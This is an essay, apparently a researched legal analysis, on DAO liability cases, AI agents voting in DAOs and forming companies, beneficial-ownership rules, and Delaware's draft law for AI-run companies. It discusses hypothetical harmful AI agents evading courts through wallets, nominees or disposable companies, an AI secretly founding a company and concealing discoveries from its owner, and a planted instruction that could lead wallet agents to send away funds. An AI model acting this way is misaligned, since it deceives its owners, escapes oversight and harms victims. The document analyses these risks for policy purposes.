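The judgment is against the DAO, and it's unclear how much individual members could have to pay. Orrick doubted in 2022 that the CFTC could collect such a penalty from token holders personally. But in a separate administrative order, the CFTC held the two founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations. The founders had settled, so no judge reviewed that conclusion. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that defining the association as the token holders who voted would discourage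 people from taking part in governance.

### Token holders as business partners

Customers who have lost money usually want to recover it from the members' own assets, which they can do if the DAO counts as a general partnership. Under California law, two or more persons form a partnership whenever they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership".

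Suppose the three hundred cyclists started charging for repairs and planned to share the profits. A stand collapses on a customer, who wins $500,000, but the common fund holds only $60,000. The customer could demand the remaining $440,000 from one well-off cyclist, who would then have to try to collect the other 299 cyclists' shares.

Customers of bZx DAO, as Ooki was first called, tried this theory in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. They sued for negligence after a thief tricked one of the DAO's developers with a fake email and stole about $55 million of digital currency in November 2021. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) lists the defendants as the DAO and its successor, the original company, the founders and two software developers. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego refused to dismiss the whole case. According to LexBlog's account of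 the ruling, defendants who allegedly held governance tokens could count as partners, and so might be liable for the entire loss.

The judge decided only that the customers' allegations, if true, could support their claim. He did not find that any token holder had been careless or owed anyone money, so the ruling was less final than Goodwin's title suggests.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* applied the theory to much larger investors. Lido pools people's ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and deposits it to help validate transactions and earn a reward. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on a public exchange in 2023 and soon sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the tokens were securities Lido should have registered. He alleged that the founders and early investors held about 64 percent of the tokens, according to crypto.news' *Investor files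 lawsuit against Lido DAO, claims unfair token control*.

After Ooki DAO failed to respond to a lawsuit and lost by default, a proposal on Lido's forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned of a similar default judgment. It requested 200,000 DAI (a digital currency that tracks the dollar) so that a company called Dolphin CL could try to get the case against Lido dismissed. The voting site Goverland records that the proposal passed.

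Dolphin then argued in court that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management". People had proposed, approved and paid for that argument, which weakened the claim that no humans managed Lido. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument in November 2024. He pointed to allegations that Lido votes on decisions, has a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees, and wrote that these were "the actions of an entity run by people".

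Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains how the judge decided which investors could be partners. Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly stayed in the case because they had allegedly bought large numbers of tokens and had taken part in governance or intended to. Statements about how their expertise could help Lido also counted against them. The judge dismissed the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it took any part in governance. None of the firms had sold Samuels his tokens, but California law would make them liable for Lido's debt if Lido had unlawfully sought buyers and the firms were its partners.

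Chhabria left the question of exactly who belonged to the partnership for a later stage. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the question is hard because every Lido token carries a vote. Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, went further and warned that "even posting in a forum" could make someone liable, DL News reported. That seems exaggerated, since Robot Ventures had invested in Lido and the judge still dismissed it from the case. But someone with 2 percent of the tokens who votes every month has no reliable way to know whether she counts as a partner, and it may be safest for her to stop paying attention. If the rule rewards holders who don't supervise the DAO, it could make harm more likely.

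Davis Wright Tremaine also note that defendants often settle once a judge refuses to dismiss a class action, because fighting on is expensive. An early ruling can therefore cost them money even if nobody ever proves the allegations. In the latest development Law360 lists for *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*, a law firm asked in January 2025 to become co-lead counsel for the investors. No court had by then decided whether Lido really was a partnership.

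### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

Ooki's token holders could change their software, which gave Judge Orrick a reason to hold the group responsible for what the software did. The developers of Tornado Cash gave up the power to change the most important part of their software.

Tornado Cash is a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain. It pools many people's deposits so that an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. This protects ordinary users' privacy and is also very useful to thieves. In 2020, more than 1,000 volunteers took part in a procedure that made the main pools permanently unalterable. A DAO still governed some other parts of the project.

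The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which barred Americans from using it. Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, and a federal judge in Texas ruled for the government in 2023, treating Tornado Cash as an association made up of its founders, developers and DAO.

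The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that something is property only if somebody can own it, and that nobody can own a smart contract which nobody can change, delete or stop others from using. Anyone with an internet connection could still use the pools while the sanctions were in force. The court said Congress would have to amend the statute if it wanted to cover such software. Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

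Unlike the rulings on Ooki, bZx and Lido, this decision came from an appeal court after full argument. But it concerns only what the government may block under one statute, and it covers only the smart contracts that nobody can change. The court didn't decide whether the people who built them had broken the law.

Prosecutors had already charged one of those people, Tornado Cash's co-founder Roman Storm, in 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla has scheduled a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027. He could face up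 to 40 years if convicted of both.

Storm has also asked Failla to overturn his conviction for lack of evidence. She heard arguments in April 2026 and had not ruled by late August, according to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*. His lawyers rely on a Supreme Court decision of March 2026 about an internet provider whose customers had infringed copyright. The court held that the provider was liable only if it intended the infringement, for instance by encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it, and that merely knowing about it wasn't enough. Storm's lawyers say the same reasoning protects someone who publishes a privacy tool and knows that criminals use it.

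Prosecutors say that although the pools couldn't be changed, Storm and his colleagues could have added controls to the website they ran, through which many customers reached the pools. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The court gave less weight to the pools being unchangeable, reasoning that the software did what its makers had designed it to do. Pertsev appealed.

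Developers can therefore still be prosecuted over code that they have made unchangeable. But the harm is harder to stop, because the pools stay open even after a developer is convicted. The threat of prison may deter other developers from releasing such code, but it can't make anyone shut down code that is already running and has no means of being turned off.

### How far people control DAOs

Most DAOs are much easier to change than Tornado Cash's pools, and a small number of people usually have the votes to do it. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, looked at ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias et al., 2023) found that ten voters held about 58 percent of the voting power in Compound, a lending platform. Some of the accounts counted belong to exchanges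 or funds that hold tokens for many people, and one person can use several accounts, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many people are in charge.

Turnout is low even when a lot of money is at stake. In July 2024, Compound's token holders voted on whether to put about $24 million of the DAO's own tokens into an investment scheme run by a group of large holders. The proposal passed by roughly 682,000 votes to 634,000, with about 13 percent of the 10 million tokens voted. The group gave up the scheme a few days later, after other members protested and negotiated a compromise.

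This concentration helps an injured person, because a few large holders are easier to find than thousands of small ones and have more money. It also explains why the Lido suit named investment firms.

Official descriptions of a DAO can hide how much its insiders do. Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing* states that "no single person or entity" can control the DAO, but it also names the executive director and the chief operating officer of a Lido foundation. Both can be true, since people can run the daily work without controlling the DAO, but a court looking for people to hold responsible would start with those two officers.

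In other projects, the dispute is over who has the final say. The entrepreneur Justin Sun sued World Liberty Financial, a crypto project linked to President Trump, in April 2026, alleging that it froze his tokens and took away his votes. He has also objected to the powers of an anonymous "guardian" account and of a group in which any three of five people can act, calling the arrangement "a dictatorship wearing the mask of a DAO". World Liberty rejects his accusations and has sued him for defamation, according to CryptoPotato's *Justin Sun Scores Court Win Against World Liberty Financial*.

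A DAO without such insiders may be open to anyone who can gather enough votes. Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, lost control of its funds this way on 17 April 2022. Its code let a two-thirds majority carry out an emergency proposal once the proposal was a day old. The attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker submitted a proposal that would send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, along with another that would donate $250,000 to Ukraine.
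2. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction.
3. The attacker exchanged the borrowed money for deposits that carried votes in Beanstalk, and so gained more than two-thirds of the total.
4. The attacker passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans.

The last three steps took seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $80 million. Every step followed the code's rules, and no human could halt the payment while someone investigated. When Beanstalk reopened that August, it had replaced the voting system with a group of people who could change the code by signing jointly.

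Beanstalk shows that a DAO's harmless original intentions offer little protection if control is for sale. A buyer could change the DAO's purpose as well as empty its treasury. Features such as a waiting period or a committee with a veto are useful protection against this, although they are slow and rather undemocratic and purists dislike them.

### AI agents as voters

An AI agent can in principle vote in a DAO as easily as a person can, since the smart contract checks only that a vote carries a valid digital signature. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, that agents have begun to take part in governance as well as trading. They found only isolated studies of agents in this role and no unified account of the security risks.

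*DAO-AI* (2025), by Agostino Capponi and colleagues, tested whether an AI agent could handle voting in DAOs. The agent decided how it would have voted on more than 3,000 past proposals, and its choices mostly matched the actual results. This is limited evidence of good judgement, because DAO members approve most proposals. The agent also had no tokens and nothing at risk.

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, said in 2025 that it was developing AI delegates that would learn members' preferences and vote on their behalf, while people would still decide the most important questions. AI agents are starting to vote with real money at stake, but mostly for people who can take back their voting power. There is no good evidence yet that an agent acting for itself has decided a major vote.

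Delegating to an agent probably wouldn't protect an investor from partnership liability. The agent is legally just the investor's instrument, so an investor whose agent votes every week is taking part in governance every week. Its position would be much closer to Paradigm's than to Robot Ventures'.

### Wrappers, and a DAO with no human voters

Lawyers responded to these cases by advising DAOs to become companies. In 2023, LexBlog cited the bZx ruling in recommending a legal wrapper to shield members. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that investors might choose only DAOs registered as LLCs, for instance in Wyoming or Utah. A wrapper gives claimants a defendant that is easy to serve, but it takes away their right to collect from members, which made the partnership theory so valuable to them. If the cyclists had formed an LLC, their injured customer could normally collect only the $60,000 in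 the fund.

Utah's statute contains an unusual exception. If a DAO refuses to obey a judgment, members who voted against paying it from the treasury may be liable in proportion to their share of the votes, the National Law Review explains. Someone with 5 percent of the votes who helped to block payment of a $100,000 judgment could owe $5,000. The rule is sensible because it spares passive investors and penalises the vote that hurts the victim most. It works only if somebody can identify the voters and they have assets to lose.

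If no human held any tokens, the reasoning in these cases would begin to fail. California's definitions of a partnership and of an unincorporated association both require two or more persons. In the Ooki case, nobody disputed that the token holders were persons, but an AI agent isn't one. A court could attribute each agent's tokens to whoever had deployed it, which would usually lead back to humans. It couldn't do so if the deployers had died or vanished, or if nobody could identify them.

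The agents might instead hold their tokens through memberless companies. The law treats companies as persons, so a judge could decide that ten of them had formed a partnership and make each liable for the whole debt. But if each company had $20,000, someone with a $2 million claim could collect at most $200,000 from the partners. The partnership theory has been powerful because the people it could make liable included rich investors.

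Wyoming law requires a DAO to dissolve once it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". When token holders use pseudonyms, the state would face the detection problem that LoPucki described. Tennessee's law, by contrast, allows management by smart contract and, as the National Law Review observes, doesn't appear to address who would be liable if such a DAO did wrong. Even if a court set aside the DAO's limited liability, it might find only code and no person who could be made to pay.

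Claimants and prosecutors could still go after the people who built or launched the software. Courts could also repeat the order for outside companies to take down the website, which Orrick thought might be the only way to give his ban any effect. That would work against a DAO with no human voters as long as it needed a website to reach its customers. But AI agents can deal with a smart contract directly, so if the customers were agents too, the DAO could lose its website and keep most of its business.

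## What a company adds to a harmful AI's reach

An AI agent that deals only with smart contracts and other agents has little need for a company. LoPucki thought software could do far more damage with one, because a company would let it take part in the ordinary economy. Bayern thought a single willing human could give it nearly as much reach. At the time, software could not yet fill in the forms to set up a company by itself. It has since become easier for an agent both to get a company and to do business without one.

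### Doing business with and without a company

Bayern (2016) lists the powers to own property, make contracts, go to court, and act as somebody's agent or through agents of one's own. To see how these powers might help a harmful AI, suppose one sets out to sell counterfeit slimming pills. It needs chemicals, a warehouse and a way to take payment.

| What the agent needs | Through a company | With only a crypto wallet | Through a stolen identity or a paid human |
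|---|---|---|---|
| To take payment | A bank account and card payments | Only from people who pay in digital currency | An account in the person's name, until the bank or the victim notices |
| To buy chemicals | A trade account | Only from sellers who ask no questions | Harder, since many suppliers refuse private buyers |
| To rent a warehouse | A lease in the company's name | Hardly possible | A lease in the person's name |
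| To enforce a deal | A lawsuit | Only what a smart contract can enforce | A lawsuit by the hired person; a stolen identity is unlikely to survive one |
| To keep going for years | The company outlasts the people who work for it | The wallet lasts as long as the agent has the key | The business stops if the person quits, dies or goes to prison |

The wallet has become much more useful since LoPucki wrote. In February 2026 the exchange Coinbase released a tool that gives any AI agent a wallet to hold money, make payments and trade. White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling such agents to send her everything they had. A real instruction of this kind might work on an agent that takes messages from strangers, and no bank could reverse the payment.

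Some hosting firms accept digital currency, so an agent could probably pay for its own servers. LoPucki's ransomware program could therefore spend more of its takings than it could in 2018. A wallet would suit the pill seller less well, because most people who want slimming pills expect to pay by card. The companies that issue the main digital dollars can also freeze the tokens in a wallet, and often do when police ask.

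North Korea has shown how much is possible with stolen identities and hired help by using them to place its IT workers in remote jobs at American companies. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in one such scheme. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million.

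An AI agent could do much of that remote work and might pass for an employee in the same way. The case supports Bayern, since one collaborator gave the workers access to hundreds of businesses, though no American employer would knowingly have hired them. It also supports LoPucki's point that a human accomplice is a weakness, because American police could reach Chapman even though they couldn't easily reach the workers.

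An accomplice can also cheat the AI by keeping a warehouse and money held in her own name, and an agent running an illegal business can hardly take her to court. If a company holds them instead, she is only a director or an employee. She might still empty the bank account, but the lease and the supplier contracts belong to the company, which can replace her.

### What a company exposes

Running a business through a company also makes it easier for courts and the state to act against it. A company has a registered agent, someone in the state who accepts court papers on its behalf. If the pill company ignores a lawsuit, a court can rule against it by default and order its bank to hand over the balance. The state can dissolve the company, sometimes just for failing to pay its annual fee. An AI agent with only a wallet has no address for court papers, and the state can't dissolve it because it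 isn't a legal entity.

Access to the courts is of limited use to a criminal business. US courts generally don't let a company represent itself, so it needs a human lawyer, who risks her licence if she knowingly helps with a fraud. The other side can demand the company's records and insist on questioning a person who speaks for it.

A company does little for an agent whose harm is quick and digital. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers over a weekend doesn't need a lease, and would lose little if a judge dissolved its company on Monday. A company is most useful for slow harm that looks like ordinary trade, such as selling dangerous products or cheating many customers out of small amounts. But such a business usually has stock and a bank balance that a court can seize.

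The main exception is a company that the agent uses for a few weeks, to open an account or order a shipment, and then abandons. Seizing the company after that achieves nothing, because it is empty. The danger depends on how quickly and cheaply an agent can get another company, and on whether each new one can be traced to a person.

### Manfred, the agent said to have formed its own company

On 1 May 2026, a small project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent Manfred had formed its own company. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) quotes ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, as saying that the agent "autonomously initiated and completed" the process. The agent wrote on its social media account, "I do not need permission to exist." It calls itself Manfred Macx, after a character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*.

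*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by BlockEden.xyz, a firm that sells services to blockchain developers, gives a fuller account. Manfred filled in Form SS-4 on the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and within seconds received an Employer Identification Number, the tax number a business needs to hire staff or open a bank account. It then opened a federally insured bank account in the name of an LLC and set up a wallet for more than thirty digital currencies. It was due to start trading by the end of May.

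Form SS-4 only gets a company a tax number, though. An LLC is created when a state accepts its formation papers, and accounts of that step conflict. BlockEden.xyz reports that no human signed the founding documents, while Claw Times (2026) reports that an agent may form a company if a human co-signs the initial filing. Claw Times also says that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself", which can't be right in law, because software can't own anything. Neither account names the state that registered the company or the owner on its papers.

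A human seems to have taken part, because the tax form requires a "responsible party", which BlockEden.xyz explains is a natural person who ultimately controls the business. If the form named Conder or somebody else, Manfred was not in charge on paper, and if it named Manfred, the form was false. The bank would have had the same difficulty, since it must check identity documents and Manfred has no passport. ClawBank says that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required", which does not settle whether a human was involved.

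BlockEden.xyz also thought that the company might have to report its owner to the Treasury under the Corporate Transparency Act, but companies formed in the United States had been exempt for more than a year.

Most likely, a human lent a name and identity documents, and the agent filled in the forms. *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* (da Costa, 2026) treats even the agent's part as a claim by its makers. Nobody has shown publicly that Manfred's company lacks a human owner, and Conder could presumably change or switch off the agent, so the company isn't an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense. If the claim about the paperwork is true, an agent can now do all the clerical work of starting a business, which is useful to anyone who wants many companies, honest or not.

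### Services that form companies for agents

Several businesses now sell this service, and they are much clearer about the human's part.

doola (2026) lets an AI agent collect the details for a Wyoming LLC in conversation, after which the founder follows a link to pay. The founder doesn't need a US Social Security number. At Naïve, a start-up that sells tools for AI-run businesses, an agent can file for an LLC in any state with one command. Dorje (2026), in *Introducing /llc*, contrasts this with older services that need a human founder "in the loop". Yet in Naïve's own procedure, every founder must first open a link and prove their identity, and the system won't file until they have all passed.

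Meow, a business banking company, has a similar check. Its agent asks four questions, including who the beneficial owner will be, and that person then verifies their identity. In Meow's walkthrough, *Form Your LLC in Claude*, this was the only step that needed a human. Claude then filed the papers in Delaware, applied for the tax number and prepared the bank application. Crawford (2026) says in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* that the whole process takes about fifteen minutes.

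These checks are stricter than those of many firms in Sharman's experiment, but they have several gaps. They happen when the company is formed, and Dorje advertises that the owner can sell it later. An owner could also pass the check, hand the decisions to software and withdraw, as in Bayern's four steps. Naïve accepts a verified "human or entity" as the party behind a filing, so the name on the papers may be another company's. An agent may also be able to avoid the checks by filing directly with a state, since Delaware doesn't ask who will own an LLC. It would then have to get past the IRS and a bank by itself.

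Crawford recommends that an owner with two or more working agents set up a separate LLC for each. If a hacker takes control of one agent, that agent can empty only its own company's account. If a customer sues over an agent's mistake, the owner's other businesses are usually safe. Dorje suggests a "disposable LLC" for a risky experiment.

Giving each agent its own company is sensible for the owner, but worse for anybody the agent injures. If one company ran ten vending machines and had $50,000, forty customers sickened by one machine could claim all of it. If each machine had its own company with $5,000, they might collect only $5,000. Crawford notes that the protection fails if the owner mixes the companies' money, and a court might also ignore the separation if the owner had given the companies too little money. But the customers would have to prove this, which could cost more than they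 could recover.

LoPucki predicted that software would create many companies cheaply. But the companies Crawford describes share one verified owner at the top, so an investigator who finds one company can probably find the rest. The IRS also gives each responsible party only one tax number a day, but an agent with one cooperative human could still have thirty companies within about a month.

Brensing (2026) describes a planned pilot that would use limited companies in the EU for AI systems, as a form of cooperation between humans and AI. Under most European company laws, these companies would need a human director.

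### What governments know about owners

Investigators who want to trace a company to a human need to know its beneficial owner. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a national database of beneficial owners, mainly because criminals used anonymous companies. The Act would have addressed LoPucki's complaint that officials don't know who controls the companies they register.

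The database fell far short of covering the companies Congress intended. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN, suspended the duty to report owners for companies formed in the United States in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also said it would delete what Americans had already reported. The duty now covers only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. Even those companies don't have to name American owners. Federal agencies had trouble using the database before the deletion plan. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* describes a report by Congress's audit office, which found that FinCEN had limited their access.

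Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the exemption, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). They argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the statute, and that deleting the records would break federal record-keeping rules. The Act is still law, and a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) notes that a later administration could bring reporting back, and FinCEN would then have to collect the records again if it had deleted them.

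Banks are now the main check. National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) notes that they must still investigate their customers. A bank must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A memberless company has no owner to name, but it would still have to name that individual, so an honest application from a company run entirely by software should fail. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* describes this paperwork as friction meant to ensure that a person stood behind the money. However, a nominee can supply the documents, and a company that uses only digital currency may never approach a bank.

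European governments collect more information about company owners. EU countries must keep registers of beneficial owners, which police and tax authorities can search. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that had opened the registers to everybody, because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering, and governments had until July 2026 to adopt that part. Britain's register is open to anyone. Since November 2025, people with significant control over a British company and new directors have had to verify their identity.

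These registers were not designed for companies run by software. EU rules require a company with no identifiable owner to name its senior managers instead. A company with no managers either would have nobody to list, and would probably list a nominee. An official who saw the same nominee listed for 4,000 companies would at least know whom to question first.

The Cayman Islands, long known for secrecy, has required most companies and LLCs to report their beneficial owners to the authorities since 2024. The list isn't open to the general public, but a prosecutor could use it, so a founder who wants anonymity is now better off in Delaware.

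### The present contest for registrations

LoPucki blamed permissive company law on the fees that governments earn from it, and Delaware has come to rely on those fees more. They supplied 27 percent of its budget in 2004. Fasken now puts them at about a third of its revenue, or more than $2 billion a year, from over two million companies.

Texas and Nevada are competing with Delaware for company registrations. Tesla moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder to challenge deals with controlling shareholders. Two months later Texas let listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent, before they can bring a derivative suit. The states are competing mostly over how easily shareholders can sue the people in charge, so a company with no shareholders gains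 nothing from it.

A state that is losing large corporations will look for other customers, which could include software-run companies. In May, BlockEden.xyz predicted that the first state to write rules for AI-run LLCs would attract most of them. Delaware announced its own proposal the following month. According to Fasken, Delaware's Secretary of State has indicated that revenue is part of the reason. Fasken warns that Delaware or another government might pass such a law mainly for the money.

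Delaware's draft offers a company but also imposes supervision, so it isn't the unregulated product that LoPucki's theory predicts. The theory would be better supported if a competitor offered the same company without the supervision. An offshore registry could try this. The Marshall Islands, for example, already has a special law for DAOs. But a company from a registry known for lax checks may have trouble opening a bank account elsewhere, which limits how much a small country can gain from them.

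### What to do with an AI that nobody owns

An agent can also end up with no company and no owner. Its owner may lose track of it, or set it running with an anonymous wallet and remove anything that connects it to her. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people will do this to avoid tax, because they can renounce an AI and still use its services. An agent might also create another agent that nobody asked for.

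Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that property law already has rules for such cases. If investigators can trace the AI to its creator, he would apply accession, the rule that gives a cow's owner her calf. In his example, a company called Parent, Inc. has an AI that searches for gaps between existing patents. Told to make a profit, the AI secretly sets up Orphan, Inc. and sells diagnostic software based on discoveries it never reported. Fagan would give Orphan, Inc. to Parent, because otherwise companies would invest less in building useful AI. Courts could also make Parent strictly liable for the AI's conduct, even if Parent had been careful.

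If nobody can trace the AI, its ownership depends on where it runs. An AI on a firm's private server would belong to the firm. On a large cloud service, Fagan would give it to whoever first takes control of it, as the law has traditionally done with wild animals. Gaining decrypted access to the code would count as capture. The new owner would then have to pay tax on the AI's earnings and be responsible for what it did.

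If the AI is harmful and worth nothing to its captor, governments or charities could offer a bounty. Fagan doesn't think declaring the government the default owner would help, because officials would still have to catch the AI and, without rivals, would have less reason to hurry.

Bounties seem useful for finding an AI that hides among normal internet traffic, though a government would need to stop people from releasing harmful programs in order to catch them. Several other problems are harder. Fagan acknowledges that breaking into a cloud account to capture an AI could be a crime today, so legislators would have to change the law on hacking. Capturing one copy of a program doesn't capture the others. Few people would want to own an AI that had just caused $2 million in injuries if they also took on the debt. If they didn't take it on, the victims would need a claim on whatever money the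 AI held.

A company could cause Fagan's scheme more trouble than a wallet does. Fagan doubts that the law allows companies with no human behind them, but in the Orphan, Inc. example he assumes that it does and still gives the company to Parent. That works only if somebody can trace the creator. If Bayern is right that the memberless vending company can exist, and nobody can trace its founder, the company still owns the vending agent. The agent therefore isn't lost or abandoned, and a bounty hunter who seized it would be taking the company's property. The state would first have to dissolve the company or persuade a court to disregard it. Meanwhile, the company could ask a court to protect its property, which an agent with only a wallet can't do.

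### How LoPucki's premises have aged

LoPucki's premise about what AI can do has become much stronger. In 2018 he had to imagine software that could run a business and handle its own paperwork. Agents now do both, although some do so badly. He estimated that forming a company took as little as an hour, and Meow advertises 15 minutes, including a bank account.

Events have also supported his pessimism about politics. Congress passed the disclosure bill he doubted it would pass, but the Treasury's exemption removed most of its effect. His related claim that officials everywhere don't know who owns companies is now weaker, because Britain, the EU and even the Cayman Islands require more information about ownership than they did. But a founder can avoid their ownership registers by forming the company in an American state.

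His premise that software needs a company to take part in the economy has weakened most. An agent can now hold and spend digital currency by itself, and the North Korean scheme shows how much remote work somebody can get under a false name. A company still lets an agent own land, use card payments and trade credit, and run a business that survives the loss of any one accomplice. For an agent that does its harm online, those advantages may not outweigh the risk of a court finding the company's address and bank balance.

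LoPucki also thought people would certainly launch algorithmic entities once the technology allowed it. Nobody has yet publicly shown one that meets his definition. If software secretly controlled a company, though, the registration papers in most American states wouldn't reveal it.

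## Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies

Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would give software-run companies their own legal form, so founders would no longer have to look for gaps in older statutes. The state would test it in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which officials relax some rules for chosen businesses and monitor the results.

The latest public text of the bill is dated 2 June 2026. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that no legislator had introduced the bill, and the article still linked to the June version. In late October, the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The legislature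 returns in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) had given the work to a subcommittee chaired by the entrepreneur Patrick Callahan, alongside a group formed by the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez.

### How a company gets into the sandbox

Anyone can form an ordinary LLC by filing a short document, but an AIC needs permission from a committee with ten voting members. Four sit on it because of their jobs: the Secretary of State (who chairs it), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor appoints two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State appoints two more people. The governor also appoints the Secretary of State, so the governor's appointees and the Secretary's would hold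 seven of the ten votes.

An applicant must describe what it wants to test, the risks to the public and how it would close the business down. It must also swear that it can switch off its agent. It may ask for exemptions from state laws and licences, though not from criminal or consumer-protection law, and the agency that enforces a rule can veto any exemption from it. For example, if a company that supplies sandwiches to hospitals asked to skip food-safety inspections, the health officials who carry them out could refuse.

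The Secretary of State's office has ten business days to review an application, and the committee normally decides within thirty days of receiving it, though extensions are possible. That leaves little time to learn how an AI agent behaves. The committee must be satisfied that the applicant can test, monitor and end the trial while protecting its counterparties (the organisations that do business with the AIC). The draft sets no similar standard for protecting anyone else. Neither a rejected applicant nor a concerned member of the public can appeal against the decision.

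### One member, a stated purpose and enough capital

An AIC's single member can be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But only organisations may apply to the sandbox, so a person who wanted an AIC during the trial would have to form another entity first.

The AIC must file a "reasonably detailed" description of its business, whereas an ordinary company can use a standard phrase. The Delaware General Assembly draft rules out only banking. A member who lets the company operate outside its stated purpose loses limited liability if they knew or should have known it was doing so. This partly revives the old single-business charter, except that the owner can now be liable when the company goes beyond its purpose.

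Under section 81-102, an AIC has adequate capital only if it passes all five of these tests:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for its kind of business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum capital amount.
- Its cash, together with investments it can quickly turn into cash, at least equals that minimum.

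The Secretary of State decides the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The second test matters because it depends on the business. A minimum that is ample for a company that proofreads contracts could be far too low for one that handles food.

### Records, disclosures and presumptions

The AI manager and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The Secretary of State can inspect these records on request, and the member must keep them for at least two years after leaving the sandbox.

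Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, when the trial will end and where to complain. It must also disclose that Delaware doesn't endorse the business and that the member has a liability shield. A counterparty that goes ahead agrees to bring any dispute to the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, so a supplier should know that it is dealing with an AI-run company.

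Section 81-103 deals with the difficulty of proving what software knew or intended. A court must presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". That could include a great many facts, since developers train large models on much of the public internet. The court must also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

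The presumptions should help people who bring civil claims under Delaware law. If the agent accepted a delivery of warm chicken and then told a hospital that it was safe, the hospital would not have to show what went on inside the model. But the presumptions would probably not help with a federal price-fixing prosecution, because in *United States Gypsum* the Supreme Court refused to let courts presume criminal intent from the effect on prices. Fasken notes that it is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice. The draft doesn't explain what evidence would overcome them, and they don't cover what the member knew.

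### Suspension, dissolution and time limits

The Secretary of State can suspend an AIC's owner from the sandbox immediately and order the company to dissolve. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has done, or is about to do, something on a list that includes breaking the law, going beyond the approved trial and acting in a way "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". This power is much wider than the state's power over an ordinary company, and it would let officials stop some harm that is legal.

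The owner can appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, but the draft rules out any further appeal. This allows fast action in an emergency but leaves a business with little protection against an official who is mistaken or has a grudge. The Court of Chancery can dissolve an AIC on grounds that include unlawful activity, inadequate capital, straying from its purpose and having had no AI agent for thirty days.

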